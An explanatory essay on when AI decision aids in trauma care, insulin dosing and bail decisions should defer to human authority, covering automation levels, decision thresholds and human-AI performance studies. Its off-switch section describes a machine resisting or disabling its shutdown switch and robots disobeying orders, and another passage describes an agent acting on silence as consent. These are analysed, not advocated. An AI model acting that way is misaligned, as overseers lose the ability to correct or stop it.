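# When AI systems should defer to human decision authority in high-stakes suggestions

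## What does it mean for an AI system to defer to a person?

Many AI systems in hospitals, courts and public agencies produce *suggestions*, such as a diagnosis, a bail condition or a dose, for a person whose job is to decide. That person holds the *decision authority*, the recognised power to make the final choice and the duty to answer for it. A system *defers* when it leaves the final choice to a person, whether or not it has made a suggestion. It may also *withhold*, showing no suggestion on a case. The subject draws on the engineering of automated machinery, on psychology and on the study of medical software, and most of its experiments come from medicine.

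In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) worked with physicians at Children's National Hospital in Washington to design DecAide, a display for the trauma room. The hospital treats about 600 injured children a year there. An ambulance crew reports the child's age, vital signs and how the injury happened. The team checks airway, breathing, circulation and mental state, then examines the child from head to toe. The team leader receives most of this information by word of mouth and can easily lose track of it. DecAide collects the findings in one place, marks the abnormal ones and colours the vital signs that are changing. One version shows only this information. The other also recommends for or against a blood transfusion and for or against neurosurgery, with an estimate of risk for each.

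The statistical model behind that estimate predicts how likely a child with these findings is to *receive* a transfusion. Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?*, a news account of the project, describes the figure as the recommendation's "probability of success", which is a different quantity. The physician has to decide whether this child needs blood now, which neither quantity quite measures. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that hospitals often transfuse patients who do not need it, and that other patients bleed to death before any blood reaches them, so a record of who received blood is an imperfect record of who needed it. Two physicians who reviewed 28 borderline charts to determine whether the patients had needed blood disagreed about four of them.

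The system supplies an ordered set of findings, a number and a proposed action. The physician has to judge whether the number fits this child, consider what the display leaves out, give the order and take responsibility for it. One surgeon in the study objected that many such decisions are "based on values and not data". That seems at least partly right, because we cannot determine from past charts how many needless transfusions are worth accepting to avoid one that comes too late.

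### From no suggestion to action alone

Engineers faced the problem of dividing work between people and computers well before modern AI. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They set out ten *levels of automation*, ranging from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer does the whole task and takes no direction. Later writers mostly use a shorter version of their three-page table, with one line per level. The table below applies that version to the transfusion. Only the second and fourth rows resemble DecAide, and the later rows are hypothetical.

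| Arrangement | In the trauma room | Level | If the physician does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | The team works from the child and the monitors | 1 | No transfusion |
| Information only | The screen lists findings and marks the abnormal ones | None of its own | No transfusion |
| Several options | The screen lists transfusing, waiting and measuring again, or operating | 2–3 | No transfusion |
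| One recommendation | The screen proposes a transfusion, perhaps with a button that places the order | 4–5 | No transfusion |
| Action unless vetoed | The order goes through after a minute unless the physician cancels it | 6 | The order goes through |
| Action within limits set beforehand | A pump adjusts the flow within a range that the physician chose | None of its own | The pump keeps adjusting |
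| Action alone | The machine starts the transfusion and may or may not report it | 7–10 | The transfusion starts |

The last column matters most for decision authority. Up to level 5, nothing changes if the physician is busy with the child's airway or has not looked at the screen. From level 6 on, the same inattention counts as consent. The pump is harder to classify because the physician does decide, but in advance and for a range of situations rather than the one that has come up. Whether the pump is deferring depends on how well the physician could foresee that situation when setting the limits.

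Two rows have no level of their own, which is a gap in the one-dimensional scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The plain version of DecAide automates much of the gathering and a little of the analysis (somebody had to tell the software what counts as an abnormal pulse), but leaves the choice to the team. The version with recommendations also automates part of the choice. In both versions, only the team carries out the transfusion.

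The stages also help show how a tool can take over more than its designers intended. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers often automate a decision when they mean to support it. When a recommendation arrives with the analysis already done, the person starts from the answer and works backwards to whether it is acceptable, which is a rather passive, supervisory task. The tool's rating on the ten-level scale stays the same because the person still chooses. Their argument is conceptual, not experimental, and it will not fit every setting equally well. For example, in the simulated cases that Mastrianni's team ran, physicians had often picked an answer before the recommendation appeared.

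Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automated systems, call the levels of automation framework "a model of questionable predictive value" and doubt that it helps anyone design highly automated systems. Sheridan himself later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the level descriptions. The levels are still a convenient vocabulary for describing who may do what, but they don't show how well the person will do the remaining work or who is accountable for the result.

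### What makes a decision high-stakes

A *high-stakes decision* is one whose errors cause serious harm that is hard to reverse, often to someone other than the decision-maker. For example, blood loss is one of the most frequent causes of preventable death among injured children, so a child who doesn't get a needed transfusion may die. A needless transfusion is less dangerous, but it can cause a reaction and uses blood that another patient may need.

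How reversible a harm is differs from how severe it is. A mistaken bail decision is usually less grave than a death, and a judge can correct it at the next hearing, but the defendant cannot get back the week already spent in jail. It also matters who bears the harm. People who suffer from their own mistakes have a strong reason to check the system's advice. But the child in the trauma room has no say in how far the physician trusts the display, and will bear most of the harm if that trust is misplaced.

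Having less time to check a suggestion also makes it less likely that somebody catches an error before it causes harm, though it does not make the harm itself worse. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion about an image can look again or ask a colleague, while a trauma team may have only a few minutes and incomplete findings. Holmberg and colleagues allow that high automation may be acceptable in "low-stakes or time-critical environments". Many of the hardest cases, including the transfusion, are both time-critical and very high-stakes, so the urgency favors automation while the stakes count against it.

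### Formal authority and actual influence

A person has *formal authority* over a decision if they give the final approval, and *actual influence* if the decision depends on their judgment. Suppose an AI system recommends whether to give a patient a transfusion, and a physician makes the final order. A rough test of the physician's influence is whether they would have ordered the same treatment if the system had recommended the opposite. If the order would have changed every time, the physician in effect decided none of the cases, even though the hospital could truthfully report that a human approved each transfusion.

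Influence is not bad in itself, since a suggestion that never changes a decision is useless. Deference depends on whether the person could have noticed that a suggestion was wrong and was free to reject it. To notice an error, the person needs some evidence besides the suggestion, time to examine it, and enough skill to interpret it.

People who rely on decision software may lose the skill to decide without it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) collects studies from several professions in which people became less able or less confident without the software they had relied on. In one, auditors who had worked mainly with support software did worse at audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience. In another, financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers' data as their reliance on AI grew, though self-reports are weaker evidence than a test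 of performance. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a related problem in industrial plants, which usually automated the process and left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator then has to handle the hardest cases without the routine work that might have maintained the skill.

Even a skilled person with time to think may hesitate to disagree with an AI system. Physicians who worked with Mastrianni and colleagues on the display worried about the legal consequences of departing from a recommendation, especially if the hospital's records preserved it. Others feared that doing so would make their team trust them less. A surgical resident expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency, assuming that its makers had trained it on the best standard, but admitted to having no idea how accurate it was. These worries concerned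 a prototype, so they do not show how often clinicians would defer when treating patients. But they do show that a person can hold formal authority and still feel unable to use it.

A system can also influence a decision without suggesting anything. Another resident pointed out that a display of findings might emphasize the wrong one, or play down something that nobody had entered. In the design interviews, a physician who saw the label "medium risk" wanted to know whether that meant yes or no. People who need to know what to do will look for an answer in whatever is on the screen, so the line between information and recommendation is less clear in practice than in the table.

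### Errors and reliance

A suggestion can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive* flags a problem that isn't there, as when the screen suggests a blood transfusion for a child who does not need one. A *false negative* misses a real problem, as when the screen recommends against a transfusion for a child who is bleeding internally. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

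AABB's *AI Model May Help Identify Trauma Patients Requiring Prehospital Transfusion* (2026) describes a model that shows how this works. On patients from outside the data used to build it, the model reached an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of about 0.87, better than common predictors such as the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure). This means that, given one randomly chosen patient who needed a transfusion and one who did not, the model will give the first the higher score about 87 per cent of the time. To turn this ranking into a suggestion, somebody must choose the score above which an alert appears.

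Suppose that 50 of 1,000 trauma patients need blood, and that at the chosen cut-off the model flags 40 of them, along with 190 of the 950 who don't need it. These figures are invented but realistic for a model of that quality. The staff see 230 alerts, of which about one in six is right, and ten patients who need blood get no alert. A lower cut-off would find some of those ten but add many more false alarms.

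Staff who see that many false alarms may develop *alert fatigue*, the habit of dismissing alerts because so many have been false. For example, a nurse who has silenced five false sepsis warnings might also silence the sixth, for a patient who does have sepsis. *Automation bias* is the opposite tendency, to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. A physician who sees the child's blood pressure falling but cancels the order for blood because of the recommendation on the screen is showing automation bias.

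*Appropriate reliance* means accepting suggestions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. A physician who orders blood on a sound recommendation and later ignores one caused by a loose sensor is relying appropriately. This is harder to measure than it sounds. Suppose an AI system makes 100 yes-or-no suggestions and 90 of them are right. A physician who accepts them all makes 90 correct decisions and catches no errors. A colleague who *overrides*, or departs from, ten suggestions at random will on average reject nine good ones and one bad one, leaving 82 correct decisions. The colleague appears more independent, but the patients do worse. The number of overrides is therefore poor evidence of judgement unless we also know which suggestions were wrong.

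The person at the screen usually does not know that either. Buijsman and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to missing signs of failure. A radiologist who sees that a patient has not held their breath during an MRI scan will pause the machine, knowing that the image would be inaccurate. AI systems seldom give such warnings. They become less reliable on cases unlike those in their training data, but the user often cannot recognize these cases, and a wrong output may come with high stated confidence. The user is left with a general claim about accuracy, which is little help in deciding whether to believe the suggestion about this particular child.

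Anyone who builds or buys such a system therefore makes three choices, sometimes without noticing. The first is who decides, including what happens when the person does nothing. The second is whether the system makes suggestions on every case, some, or none, and whether it suggests one action or several. The third is what the screen shows with a suggestion so that the person can check it. These choices are partly independent. In both versions of DecAide, the physician decides and sees the same findings, and the only difference is that one version also shows a recommendation and its risk estimate.

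## When should the decision stay with a person?

A hospital could let its transfusion software place the order, have the software ask a physician first, or leave the software off. The best choice depends on how likely the order is to be right, how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and how much the physician's answer would improve the decision. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, combines these factors in one calculation. That calculation leaves out some of the reasons people give for keeping a person in charge, and those reasons need separate arguments.

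### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out a rule for this choice while developing LookOut, a Microsoft program for scheduling meetings. LookOut read the user's open email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. Horvitz gave a value to each possible result, such as a wanted appointment or a needless interruption. The program should choose the option with the highest *expected value*, the average of those values weighted by their probabilities.

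This produces two probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, acts above the higher one, and asks in between. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted window is more of a nuisance to someone concentrating on other work, so the threshold for opening one should be higher. A missed appointment matters more to someone in a hurry, which lowers the threshold for acting.

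LookOut's users knew whether they wanted a meeting, so Horvitz did not need to allow for wrong answers. A physician does not always know whether a child needs blood, and in a high-stakes version of the rule the cost of asking has to include the person's own errors. Let p be the probability that an action is needed. Suppose that a missed action costs 100, that asking costs 2, and that the person gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time. Let W be the cost of a wrong action, one that nobody needed. The expected costs are then:

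- doing nothing: 100p
- acting: W(1 − p)
- asking: 2 + 0.1 × 100p + 0.1 × W(1 − p)

If a wrong action causes a loss W of 20, the expected loss is 20 − 20p from acting and 4 + 8p from asking. Acting is better when p is above 16/28, or about 0.57. If W is 100, the expected loss from asking is 12 whatever p is, and acting is better only when p is above 0.88. Software with a 70 per cent chance of being right should therefore act if W is 20 and ask if W is 100, on the same evidence. The table shows some variations.

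| Wrong action costs | Asking costs | The person | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | Is right 90% of the time | p below 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.57 | above 0.57 |
| 100 | 2 | Is right 90% of the time | p below 0.12 | 0.12 to 0.88 | above 0.88 |
| 100 | 2 | Is right 60% of the time | p below 0.42 | 0.42 to 0.58 | above 0.58 |
| 20 | 15 | Is right 90% of the time | p below 0.17 | never | above 0.17 |
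| 20 | 2 | Always agrees to the action | p below 0.17 | never | above 0.17 |

In the fourth row, asking does much more harm, as it might in a trauma room where a minute's delay hurts the patient. Asking is then not worthwhile at any value of p, even though the person's judgment is as good as before.

The last row describes someone who approves whatever the software proposes. Every wrong action still goes ahead, so the expected loss from asking is W(1 − p) + 2. That is exactly 2 more than the expected loss from acting without asking, whatever the values of p and W, because the interruption itself adds 2. A hospital that requires this kind of approval interrupts its physicians and gets no protection in return. It may even become less safe if other staff check less carefully because they think the physician is checking.

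The calculation also needs a trustworthy p. A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose that a wrong action costs 100, asking a person costs 12, and the software reports 95 per cent confidence in cases where it is right only 80 per cent of the time. The software will act because it expects an average cost of 5, but the actual average will be 20.

The estimate of the person's accuracy is just as unreliable. The rule sends people the cases the software is unsure about, and people may find those cases hard too. If a physician who is right 90 per cent of the time overall is right only 70 per cent of the time on the cases that reach them, the threshold for acting falls from 0.88 to 0.68. Few hospitals are likely to know either number precisely. But as Horvitz points out, designers who simply pick a threshold have still assumed some set of costs, even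 if they never wrote it down.

### An agent that asks permission

An *AI agent* is software that carries out a series of steps for a user, such as editing files or sending messages. Its designers can have it ask for approval before a step that nobody can undo. Horvitz's rule extends to this situation, although he was writing about calendars and the figures here are invented.

Suppose an agent is clearing storage for a clinic and is 95 per cent sure that the manager wants an old folder deleted. A wrong deletion does 100 units of harm, and interrupting the manager to ask does 2. The manager approves every deletion that should go ahead and catches a share c of those that should not. Asking therefore prevents 0.05 × c × 100 = 5c units of harm on average, which exceeds the harm of interrupting only if the manager catches more than 40 per cent of the mistakes. If the agent is 99 per cent sure,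 asking prevents only 1 unit even when the manager catches every mistake, so the agent should delete the folder without asking.

Now suppose the folder might hold the only copy of some patients' records, and a wrong deletion would mean a loss of 10,000. At 99 per cent confidence, asking saves 100c on average, so it is worth asking even a manager who catches just over 2 per cent of the mistakes. High confidence is therefore a poor reason not to ask when the step is irreversible and the possible loss is large.

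An agent that asks about everything would undermine this. A manager who receives fifty requests a day about harmless steps may start to approve them without reading them, so that c is close to zero when a dangerous one arrives.

Making the step reversible is often better. Horvitz recommended that a program do less when it is unsure. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week rather than guessing. The agent could likewise move the folder to a place where the clinic can recover it for a month. The agent also needs a rule for what to do when nobody replies. If the user ignored LookOut's question, the question disappeared and LookOut did not create an appointment. An agent that deletes the folder after ten minutes without a reply has replaced a request for permission with a chance to object, which the manager may never have known about.

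### The off-switch game

In these examples, a designer decides when the software should ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a machine that chooses its own actions by expected value would let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective seems to have a reason not to, because it cannot achieve the objective while switched off. The paper's answer depends on whether the machine is uncertain about what the person wants.

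In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. U is positive if the action would help and negative if it would do harm. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch the robot off.

Acting immediately is worth E[U], the average value of U, and switching off is worth 0. The better of these is max(E[U], 0). A rational person lets the action proceed only if it helps, so waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. For every possible U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so the same holds for the averages:

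E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose a robot's action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −30. Acting immediately is worth 8 − 6 = 2. Waiting for a person to decide is worth 8, because the person blocks the action if it would be harmful. The gain of 6 comes entirely from avoiding harm that the robot could not have identified by itself.

If the robot is certain that the action is good, waiting for a person's approval gains nothing, and any chance of a mistaken veto makes waiting a loss. An overconfident system will therefore calculate that it has little reason to defer in the cases where a person most needs to stop it. Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number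 of actions it can choose from.

The result also depends on the person being a good judge. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, to use the paper's example, should not give the toddler an off switch. In the numerical case above, if the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the stakes, waiting is worth 8 − 14e. This is better than acting as long as e is below about 0.43. If the chance that the action is worth 10 rises from 80 to 95 per cent, the limit on e falls to about 0.14. A person who is wrong 20 per cent of the time is therefore worth waiting for when the robot's confidence is 80 per cent, but not when it is 95 per cent.

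Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and E[π′] is how steeply that probability rises, on average, as the action becomes more valuable. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The product σ² × E[π′] is large when the robot is uncertain and the person responds to the action's actual value. The amount subtracted, |μ| × Pr(C), is what the robot would lose if the person's corrections were random. If the person is no more likely to allow good actions than bad ones, E[π′] is zero and waiting cannot help.

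The original off-switch game assumes that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, which may not be true of a tired physician at night. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and the normal distribution, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics for any pattern of belief and error. The original game is also limited because it has a single decision, no penalty for waiting, and a robot that can learn only from the person. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

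In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who knows what they want but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot can infer the person's preferences from the pattern of orders. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot follows every order only if the person never errs. Otherwise it can do better by sometimes disobeying, and it eventually gains more from disobeying a more error-prone person.

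This proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. In simulations where the model left some of it out, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always followed orders. For example, a dosing program with no information about kidney function might treat a physician's cautious orders as mistakes and raise the doses. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less damage in the simulations and made the robot more obedient.

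Milli and colleagues propose that a robot obey for an initial period and test whether its model can account for each order on its own. If it often cannot, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should err towards obedience while their models are unreliable. That seems sensible for a system nobody has tested thoroughly, but it is harder to defend for one that has already proved more accurate than the people supervising it.

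### When people make the results worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone by 0.23. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the combinations.

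In one study in the set, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews correctly 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and people using the AI 69 per cent. In classifying images of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people scored 81 per cent and people using the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Their hypothesis would explain why oversight works worst where the system's advantage is greatest.

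Liu and colleagues published a newer meta-analysis of 52 health care studies. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, it found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. Rajiva Gupta, a hospital physician, gives figures for what appears to be the same analysis in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. Clinicians with AI scored seven percentage points higher than clinicians alone, and fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that clinicians using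 language models did not always outperform the models alone.

Emanuel and colleagues took this argument furthest in a 2026 article in JAMA, the American medical journal. They think AI alone will probably soon provide better care than physicians, with or without AI, at five cognitive tasks, including taking a history and choosing tests. According to epocrates' summary of the article, *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 76 per cent for physicians who used it. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment in 90 per cent of cases and primary care physicians in 37 per cent.

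Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases and simulations, and two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. The models tested are out of date, which probably helps the authors' argument, since newer ones would likely score higher on the same cases. A better reason for doubt is that a correct diagnosis may not change the patient's outcome. Gupta cites a 2026 trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses without significantly reducing treatment failure.

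Trained professionals can make an accurate system's results worse. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, written by psychologists for In-Mind, suggests that this happens because people underestimate these systems, trust human judgement more, and want to contribute something. It also notes that people usually have no sign of which recommendation is wrong. The article still argues against removing people, partly because performance could then never exceed the AI's. That possibility is a good reason to improve how people and AI work together, but it does little to justify accepting worse results in the meantime.

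The experiments may also understate what people could do with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's results in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. In the ten studies that gave feedback, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone, while in those without feedback they tended to do worse. The difference is tentative, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those ten may explain it.

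Long experience with a system is not much use if nobody discovers which decisions were mistaken, and professions differ in how much feedback they get. A radiologist can learn from later biopsies, but a judge never finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### What a person can add

Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ask why a person should take part at all if the AI is more accurate and no ethical or legal considerations apply. One common answer is that people can correct the AI in unusual cases. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* (analytica-world) describes a study in which people and AI made systematically different errors on written cases, so each could compensate for the other.

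But this supports asking for the physician's opinion more clearly than it supports giving the physician the last word. As Berger and colleagues note, researchers have repeatedly found gains from statistically combining independent human and AI judgements, and the combined result can go against the physician's judgement. People are also not always better at difficult cases. In a comparison that Emanuel and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9 per cent of a subset. Complex cases are not necessarily unlike the training data, so this comparison does not settle whether physicians do better on cases that are. A hospital would do better to test that claim on its own unusual cases than to assume it.

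The argument from missing information is stronger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that even a robot with perfect knowledge of a person's preferences might not know a fact that would make its plan disastrous. Written test cases largely exclude this problem because they give the physician and the AI the same information. At the bedside, a physician may see that a child has turned pale, or hear from a parent about a medicine missing from the chart.

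Knowledge that the software lacks justifies only the overrides that depend on it. A hospital could ask staff who depart from a suggestion what they knew that the software did not. It could then compare patient outcomes when staff named such a fact with outcomes when they did not. Staff may lose this advantage if they have time to enter the missing fact and get a new suggestion, but in an emergency they often won't have time.

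Some disagreements are about values rather than facts. The worked example used 100 for a missed action and 20 or 100 for a wrong one, and data about past patients can't determine those numbers. Suppose software is 70 per cent sure that an operation would extend a patient's life. A patient who wants every chance of living longer may consider an unnecessary operation a minor harm, while another may dread spending their last months recovering from surgery. The same probability can therefore justify operating on one patient and not the other.

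The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman make a similar point about treatment in a 2026 commentary, described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and patients often differ in health, circumstances and goals from the people in clinical trials. Better diagnosis would not remove this problem. But this is a reason to give authority chiefly to the patient, whose wishes a hurried physician may also misjudge. It is also compatible with the patient stating those wishes beforehand, so that no one has to approve each later step.

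Parsons and Rodman argue mainly from accountability. They see the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows". They add that clinicians really own the risk only if they still reason about the decision and have a stake in the result, so a physician who signs whatever appears on the screen would not qualify. They expect a clinician who must answer for the outcome, and may see the patient again, to weigh the options differently from a system with no stake in the outcome.

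That expectation is plausible, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discussed accountability and rarely tested it. Accountability could also make decisions worse. The In-Mind article suggests that people interfere with accurate systems partly because they feel responsible for the result and think it is wrong to merely approve it. In one of the few experiments on the subject, Liu and Wu (2026) tested different ways of dividing responsibility between physicians and AI. They concluded that a "dynamic" division may let hospitals use AI more fully without harming clinicians' diagnostic performance. That conclusion doesn't settle whether patients get a better answer when something goes wrong.

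A hospital or manufacturer can pay compensation even if no physician approved the order, so the need to hold someone responsible does not by itself require human approval of every case. But without that approval, the institution cannot easily provide someone afterwards who considered this patient and can explain why they took the risk. How much accuracy to give up to have such a person is a question of values, and patients may reasonably disagree about it.

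Another reason to involve people is contestability, the ability of those affected to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. If a judge denies bail, the defendant can dispute the facts and ask for another hearing. The challenge is meaningful only if the person who hears it has the power to change the result and does not simply repeat the software's recommendation.

People can have a right to challenge a decision even if a person didn't make it originally. An agency could automate the first decision and give everyone a right of appeal, which might work for a benefit payment that it can later correct. An appeal would not help a child who bled to death because the software recommended against a transfusion. Appeals also reveal only some mistakes, since a defendant whom the court wrongly released has no reason to complain. Contestability therefore supports human review after decisions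 that officials can reverse, and human involvement before decisions that they cannot.

### Deciding in advance

A person can hold authority without approving each action. For example, the UpDoc system tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system may withhold advice or direct a patient to seek help.

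These possibilities roughly match Horvitz's options. Giving a dose within the limits is acting, withholding advice is doing nothing, and sending the patient to a clinician is a way of asking. The arrangement suits frequent, individually small decisions, because consulting a clinician about every dose would be slow and expensive.

Limits also reduce the harm a wrong action can do. In the worked example, acting became better than asking above a probability of 0.57 when the harm from a wrong action was set at 20. If a limit cut that harm to 5, the threshold would fall to about 0.17. By setting the limit, the clinician would make it safer for the software to act alone, even though its accuracy would not change.

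A dose limit alone cannot cover every situation. Suppose a clinician sets a maximum for a patient who eats normally, and the patient then catches a stomach infection and stops eating. The usual dose could now lower their blood sugar dangerously, even though it is within the limit. The clinician would also need to set conditions, such as requiring the system to stop and refer anyone who is vomiting. The system would need to ask about vomiting, because a sick patient may not think to report it.

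Withholding advice can also be dangerous, since a patient who receives no instruction still has to decide whether to take insulin. The clinician should decide in advance what the patient should do without an instruction and how soon someone will review the case. The clinician should also set a date to review the limits, because the patient's weight, diet and other medicines may change over several months. Without that review, the patient may be taking insulin under limits the clinician chose for different circumstances.

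## Which suggestions should a system offer at all?

A clinician who sets limits for an insulin program has already accepted that the program should suggest doses. The manufacturer usually made that choice earlier. A product's designers choose which kinds of suggestions it offers and in which cases it shows them, since a suggestion that helps with most patients may mislead staff about the rest. Designers can settle much of the question of which kinds to offer by thinking hard about the task, but to choose the cases, they need data on what people decide with and without the suggestion.

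### Screening a kind of suggestion

Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose that organisations work through a series of questions before building a predictive tool. They draw on validity theory, the part of social science concerned with whether a measurement captures what researchers want to measure. For suggestions, organisations could ask whether anyone can act on the suggestion, whether the predicted quantity stands for what matters, whether the user can check the suggestion in time, whether following it would make it look correct, and whether the question is really about values.

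A correct prediction can leave its user with nothing useful to do. Some universities use software to predict which students will drop out. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a student who will probably leave because they plan to move to another city. A tutor can do little about that, but extra teaching might keep a student who is failing courses. A list ranked by the chance of leaving puts both students near the top. The university needs to know which students would stay if it helped them, and that requires evidence about similar students who did and did not get help. Whether a suggestion is useful can also depend on who receives it. A warning that a patient needs blood is useless to an ambulance crew that carries none, but the hospital could use it to have blood ready.

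A model may also accurately predict the wrong thing. Optum's ImpactPro software predicts what each patient's care will cost to help health organisations choose patients for a programme for people at high medical risk. As Wang and colleagues recount, Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that cost is often a poor stand-in for need, partly because people have unequal access to care. Of two equally ill patients, one might see several specialists and run up bills of $9,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $3,000. Even a perfect predictor of cost would rank the first patient higher, so making the model more accurate would not help. The designers could count chronic illnesses instead, although a patient who rarely sees a doctor will also have fewer diagnoses on file. Similarly, courts want to know who will commit a crime, but they have records only of arrests, which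 depend partly on where the police patrol.

Whether a user can check a suggestion depends on its form and the time available. A pharmacist can look up two drugs named in an interaction warning in a minute, but a nurse has nothing to look up when given a score that combines hundreds of readings. If nobody can check the score before acting on it, the designers should either find a simpler version or ask whether the system is accurate enough to act alone. Simpler versions sometimes lose little accuracy. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, had access to 137 pieces of information about each person. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Dressel and Farid that a simple formula using two of them performed almost as well.

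### Predictions that make themselves look correct

Some suggestions change what happens to people in ways that hide the suggestions' mistakes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital wants to reserve it for patients who will probably live long enough to benefit. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

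The table adds invented numbers to their example, with 100 patients in each group.

| Tumour | Predicted survival | Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survivors when only slow-growing tumours do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40 | 20 |

Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, and the patients who still get radiotherapy gain nothing from it. Yet the model's area under the curve rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups now differ more than before. A hospital that monitored only this figure would conclude that the model was working.

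The reverse can happen when doctors treat the patients at *highest* risk. If a model identifies people who are likely to have heart attacks and medication then prevents many of those attacks, the model's ranking gets worse because it helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a hospital might withdraw a helpful model for this reason. To interpret a change in accuracy, the hospital has to know whom it treated before it used the model and whom the model led it to treat.

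Calibration is more informative in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 40 per cent survival for a group in which only 20 per cent now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it has not changed any treatment decision that mattered. Passing both tests therefore suggests that the model is useless for choosing treatment. Their proof covers a simple setting, with one treatment, one yes-or-no feature and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. Retraining the model on the new data after it fails the second test can also be the wrong repair, because the model will then predict 20 per cent survival for fast-growing tumours and make withholding radiotherapy look even more reasonable.

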